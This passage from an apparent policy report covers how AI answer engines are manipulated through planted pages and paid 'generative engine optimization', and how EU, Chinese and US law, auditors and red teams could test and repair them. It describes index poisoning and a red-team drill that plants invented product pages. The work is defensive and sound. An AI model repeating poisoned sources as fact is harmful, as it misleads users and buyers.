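| A way to notify users, with prepared wording | correcting people within hours |
| A named person on duty with authority to act | repairs at night and on holidays |
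| An appeals route for removed pages | restoring true content that someone reported falsely |

Storing every daily copy of a large index may cost too much. A service could keep daily copies for a month and monthly ones for a few years, as many organizations do with backups. The service also needs to protect these copies, since an attacker with inside access could alter or delete them before changing the live system.

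Staff should rehearse rollback because it can fail unexpectedly. The previous model may not work with the current index, or the only person who knows how to restore it may be on leave. A red team can test the process by planting a page about an invented product without telling staff when. It then records how long staff take to detect the page, stop the service from giving answers based on it, remove every copy and notify the test accounts that saw those answers. The exercise should also include a false report against a genuine page, to measure how long an honest publisher waits for the page to be restored.

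## Who can require these protections, and who checks them?

Most of the law that applies to AI information services was written to address other subjects, such as social media, advertising or the dangers of very capable models. Some of it covers manipulation well, but much of it narrowly fails to cover the false pages and paid placements that do the most damage.

### Europe treats ChatGPT as a search engine

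The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates each service as either a very large online platform, such as a social network, or a very large online search engine. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The duties apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

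The legal label given to an AI service affects who is responsible for its answers. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) explains that platform law rests on "safe harbour", which protects a company from liability for what its users upload. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that the model's output was somebody else's content.

The search label also has a gap, because ChatGPT often answers without searching. In Stan's example of a local election, the DSA should cover a request for the candidates' names but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, who are only part of its audience. They think the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI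 has to assess, but nobody has tested that argument.

AI features inside a service the Commission has already designated are a simpler case. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's view that the DSA can cover large AI models in such services, which would include the AI summaries in Google Search. An answer engine with fewer than 45 million users does not have these duties, even if it runs on a cheap model that attackers can easily manipulate.

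### What a designated service has to do

The DSA's adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, requires a designated service to assess its "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include harm to elections, public health, media pluralism and consumer protection. The service must analyse how "intentional manipulation" affects each risk and consider differences between regions and languages, so an assessment based only on English answers would not meet this requirement.

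The service must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. The DSA lists algorithm testing among the measures a service may take, so it does not strictly require a red team.

An independent auditor checks compliance every year at the company's expense. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises. If the auditor's opinion is not "positive", the company has a month to set out its planned changes or justify making none.

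Outside researchers get two kinds of access. Anyone who meets conditions on independence, funding and data security can study data that is already public on the service. Researchers at recognised institutions can also apply for internal data. The company may object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but a national regulator decides. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this route to find out whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Access to internal data matters more for chatbots than for social networks, because outsiders normally see only a chatbot's replies to their own questions.

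A service that shows advertisements must also keep a public archive of them that names whoever paid. OpenAI has announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe, so it will need one. The archive would not reveal a network like the Chinese one, because the network's clients pay for articles on other websites and buy nothing from the service that cites those articles.

The public may not see OpenAI's first risk assessment until April 2028. The assessment is due in January 2027, but the first audit can take until January 2028, and OpenAI then has three more months to publish both documents. The company can also remove passages that would expose weaknesses, but the Commission gets the full version and the reasons for each cut.

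The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, and it has already used the wording on manipulation in a case. Romania's constitutional court annulled the presidential election of late 2024 after reports of an influence campaign on TikTok. The Commission then opened proceedings against TikTok. The EFF, a US civil-liberties group, describes the proceedings as focusing on coordinated manipulation of TikTok's recommendations. TikTok had devoted eight pages of its own risk report to elections and civic debate, but writing about a risk doesn't prove that a company has dealt with it.

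### The AI Act tests models, not services

The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of models rather than of information services. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from very strong capabilities and could spread widely. Their developers must evaluate them, with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to a model, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

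The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the developers concerned have signed a code of practice on how to comply. The code lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks to assess, but this refers to models that manipulate people. A developer could test for that thoroughly without ever testing how its model responds to a false page planted in a search index.

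Neither the DSA nor the AI Act requires an answer engine to test its whole service, which is the test it most needs. The DSA covers the whole service, including its index and ranking, but leaves testing optional, while the tests that the AI Act requires focus on the model. The DSA allows the Commission to issue guidelines on particular risks, so the Commission could close much of this gap without new legislation by recommending regular tests with planted pages.

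European law can also restrain a defence, as Google found when the Commission investigated its spam policy.

### China's advertising rule and its 2026 campaign

China requires advertisements to be recognisable. Under this rule, publishers have had to label product reviews and shared experiences as advertising since 2023 if they include a purchase link. Articles written for answer engines often need no link, because they are meant to be read by a search system. The general rule still covers them, but an official has to show that somebody paid.

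Ge (2026), in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, argues that existing law can deal with generative engine optimization (GEO) if officials read several statutes together. Ge divides GEO into four kinds: improving sources, covering many rare questions, controlling a reputation and interfering with the model. Each kind must be truthful, transparent, legitimate and proportionate. The legal grounds are the rules on false publicity, advertising labels and unfair competition. Under this approach, a shop that improves its own product page faces little legal risk, while a vendor that invents reviews could break several rules at once.

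Better enforcement of the labeling rule wouldn't help readers who see only the AI answer, because the word "advertisement" appears on the source page. The rule would protect them only if the answer engine repeated the label or left the page out.

On 30 April 2026, less than seven weeks after the consumer-rights broadcast of 15 March, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). It was the second such campaign in two years, and MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) lists data poisoning among its new targets. An English version of the notice from GMT8 Press names three forms of poisoning: tampering with training data, forging authoritative data and malicious marketing through GEO.

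No regulator appears to have announced a fine for GEO. In February, before the broadcast, China's market regulator publicised several cases of unfair competition involving AI. The best documented is described in Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued CNY 200’000 fine against Shanghai Qiaopin*. It led to a fine of 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), but it was about automated calling software for loan brokers and had nothing to do with GEO.

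A fine of that size would be large compared with the price of the placements. The bicycle brand's campaign would have cost about 11,700 yuan at the lowest reported price, so a 6% chance of such a fine would double its expected cost, which a national advertiser could still easily afford. The fine for an unrecognisable advertisement falls on its publisher, so it would hardly affect the client or the agency.

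More law may follow. The same annual broadcast exposed abuses in targeted advertising about a decade ago. *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, by the advertising lawyers' network GALA, describes the several years of enforcement and the substantial revision of the Advertising Law that came afterwards. GALA expects something similar for AI.

### American law on catastrophes and on deception

US states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois will require yearly independent audits starting in 2028.

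These laws concern severe harms. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A chatbot would probably not reach that threshold by recommending a useless liver tablet to a million people or by repeating a lie about a candidate.

Consumer-protection law fits paid manipulation much better. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and it has used this power against false claims about AI products, as in the case against the company Growth Cave described in DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026). In May 2026, Cox Media Group and two other marketing firms agreed to pay nearly $1 million over an advertising service that supposedly listened to people's conversations through their devices, according to Bloomberg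 Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026). The FTC said the service would have broken the law even if it had worked.

The Cox case is close to one kind of GEO fraud, in which a vendor charges clients for a guaranteed place in AI answers but can't deliver it. Neither case tested deception of the people who read those answers. A 2024 FTC rule forbids a company from presenting a review site it controls as independent. A company that pays an agency to post on other people's accounts may fall outside that rule, though hiding the payment could still be deceptive. The FTC polices commerce, so it mostly can't act against political propaganda.

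### Voluntary promises and shared warnings

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google did not sign, so the promises don't cover its search summaries.

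A company that promises to test "where appropriate" can decide that testing is never appropriate and still keep its promise. Voluntary codes under the DSA are stronger, because the yearly audit also checks whether a company has kept the commitments it made in them. If the signatories moved their testing promise into such a code and specified when testing is required, an auditor could find a company in breach.

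Shared warnings could help more than general promises because one network can reach several services, as the Chinese one did. The first operator to discover the network's accounts could save the others months of work. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre where companies and agencies would exchange information about threats to AI security, with a focus on critical infrastructure. Banks and power companies already use such centres. A similar centre for information services would need to cover planted pages, coordinated accounts and methods of evasion, in several languages.

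A shared list also spreads mistakes. If the error rate in the hand-checked sample from the Chinese network held for all the accounts in the analysis, a list would wrongly include about 150 publishers. Every service that blocked the listed accounts would drop those publishers on the same day. An attacker or a government could also try to get an honest critic added to the list. Operators should therefore share the evidence, such as matching texts and posting times, and let each service decide for itself. Entries should expire, and publishers should be able to find out whether they are listed.

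### Comparing the overseers

| Overseer | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | everything, if it asks | often little technical knowledge | weak if the owner chooses its members | can order changes and dismiss managers |
| Independent auditor | data, premises and staff under the DSA | strong on procedures, less tested on attacks | the company pays, within legal limits | none, but the company must answer its findings |
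| Regulator | can demand data and, for some models, test them | depends on its budget and staff | free of the company but not always of politics | orders and large fines |
| Journalists and researchers | mostly what any user sees | good at finding new attacks | usually free of the company, but they have funders and employers | publicity only |

Journalists and researchers have found many of the attacks despite having the least access. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that the March broadcast drew on an investigation by China Media Group. China Media Group is a state broadcaster, so it can expose a marketing company far more easily than it can expose manipulation by the government.

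A board could act fastest, especially against an employee who has changed the system prompt. The DSA helps by requiring a head of compliance who reports directly to the board and cannot be removed without its approval. This does little against an owner who controls the board, so in that case a regulator or a court would have to act.

Auditors can inspect material that must stay secret. They don't have to rely on a company's account of it, because EU rules reproduced by Eurlexa count tests as audit evidence, alongside documents and interviews. An accounting firm may need to hire specialists who know how to attack an answer engine.

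Researchers, auditors and regulators work best in sequence. A researcher who finds odd answers can publish them, an auditor can look for the cause inside the company, and a regulator can order the company to fix it. A regulator that acts only on what companies choose to report will probably miss what the researcher would have found.

### A state can slant answers too

The most serious objection to requiring these protections is that a government with the power to regulate manipulation can use it to censor. A ministry could describe criticism as a coordinated campaign, or a company could drop lawful pages because it fears a fine.

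China's campaign shows how easily the two purposes mix. It protects shoppers from fake reviews, but Xinhua reports that it also targets AI material with "harmful values" and "distorted cultural narratives". Huanqiu's *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!* carries a Ministry of State Security warning that treats AI poisoning as a danger to political security. An official could use the same powers against a false claim about face cream or an accurate report that embarrasses the party. The official accounts give no example of action against accurate reporting, but they would be unlikely to include one.

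Democracies face a milder version of this problem. "Negative effects on civic discourse", one of the risks in the DSA, is vague enough for officials to read their own political preferences into it. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* argues that the Commission should for this reason avoid defining harmful speech and instead set procedures for civil society to develop the standards over time. This makes open censorship harder, but it also shifts part of the dispute to which groups take part, since a government can fund or invite the ones it likes.

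A second safeguard is to regulate conduct instead of opinions. Hidden payment and fake identities can be offences whatever the content claims, and an official can prove them without ruling on who is right about a war or a vaccine. Coordination is a less reliable sign of wrongdoing. The Telegram subscribers who voted down Community Notes were probably real people, as are trade union members who all post on the same day. In *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI*, Şimşek (2026) would reserve criminal law for narrower harms, such as fraud, impersonation and election interference.

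The DSA also limits emergency powers. In a crisis the Commission can require a service to act, but only as far as strictly necessary and for three months, extendable by up to three more. The Commission must publish its decision, and the company chooses the specific measures. Informal pressure is harder to control because it may leave no public trace. Operators could record every government request about sources or answers in a tamper-evident log and publish each request after a fixed delay.

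None of these safeguards would restrain a government that controls its own courts. Where courts are independent, the objection is a good reason to limit the regulator's powers but a poor reason to have no regulator. An owner can slant answers too, and doesn't have to publish a decision first. A regulator needs the power to make a service disclose, test and repair, but not to dictate what an answer says.

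### What an auditor could check now

Many of these duties are specific enough to audit today, but mostly as procedures. Whether the procedures work is much harder to establish.

| Duty | What an auditor can check now | What still lacks an agreed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk of manipulation | whether the assessment covers manipulation and each language | how large the risk is |
| Reduce the risk effectively | whether the promised measures are running | how much harder they make an attack |
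| Test the model adversarially | whether tests took place and what they found | whether the testers were strong enough |
| Archive advertisements | whether a test advertisement appears with its payer | how much undeclared advertising gets into answers |
| Give researchers data | how long requests took and how many the company resisted | whether the data were good enough to find a campaign |

Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* examines companies' second round of DSA reports on elections and calls for indicators that would let outsiders verify whether the measures work. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, has not supplied these indicators. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the Board's first yearly report for declining to judge whether companies comply and for failing to identify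 good practice, as the DSA requires.

Existing benchmarks are not enough to check these protections. Ferentinos and colleagues call misinformation benchmarks a "very imprecise indicator" of a model's quality, partly because the questions and answers can end up in the model's training data.

A regulator could start with a narrower measure, the share of invented claims that a service repeats when an attacker spends a fixed sum on each. Suppose testers spend €40,000, or €100 on each of 400 harmless claims about products that don't exist, and the service repeats 40 of them. Its rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That would show that the service had exceeded a 5% limit, but not that it was better than a rival with a rate of 12%. The testers would need to invent new products for each round of testing and publish the claims from accounts that the operator didn't recognise.

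Such a test would not cover slanted answers about real political disputes. Judging those requires an agreed standard of fairness, and the DSA does not assign anyone to set one.
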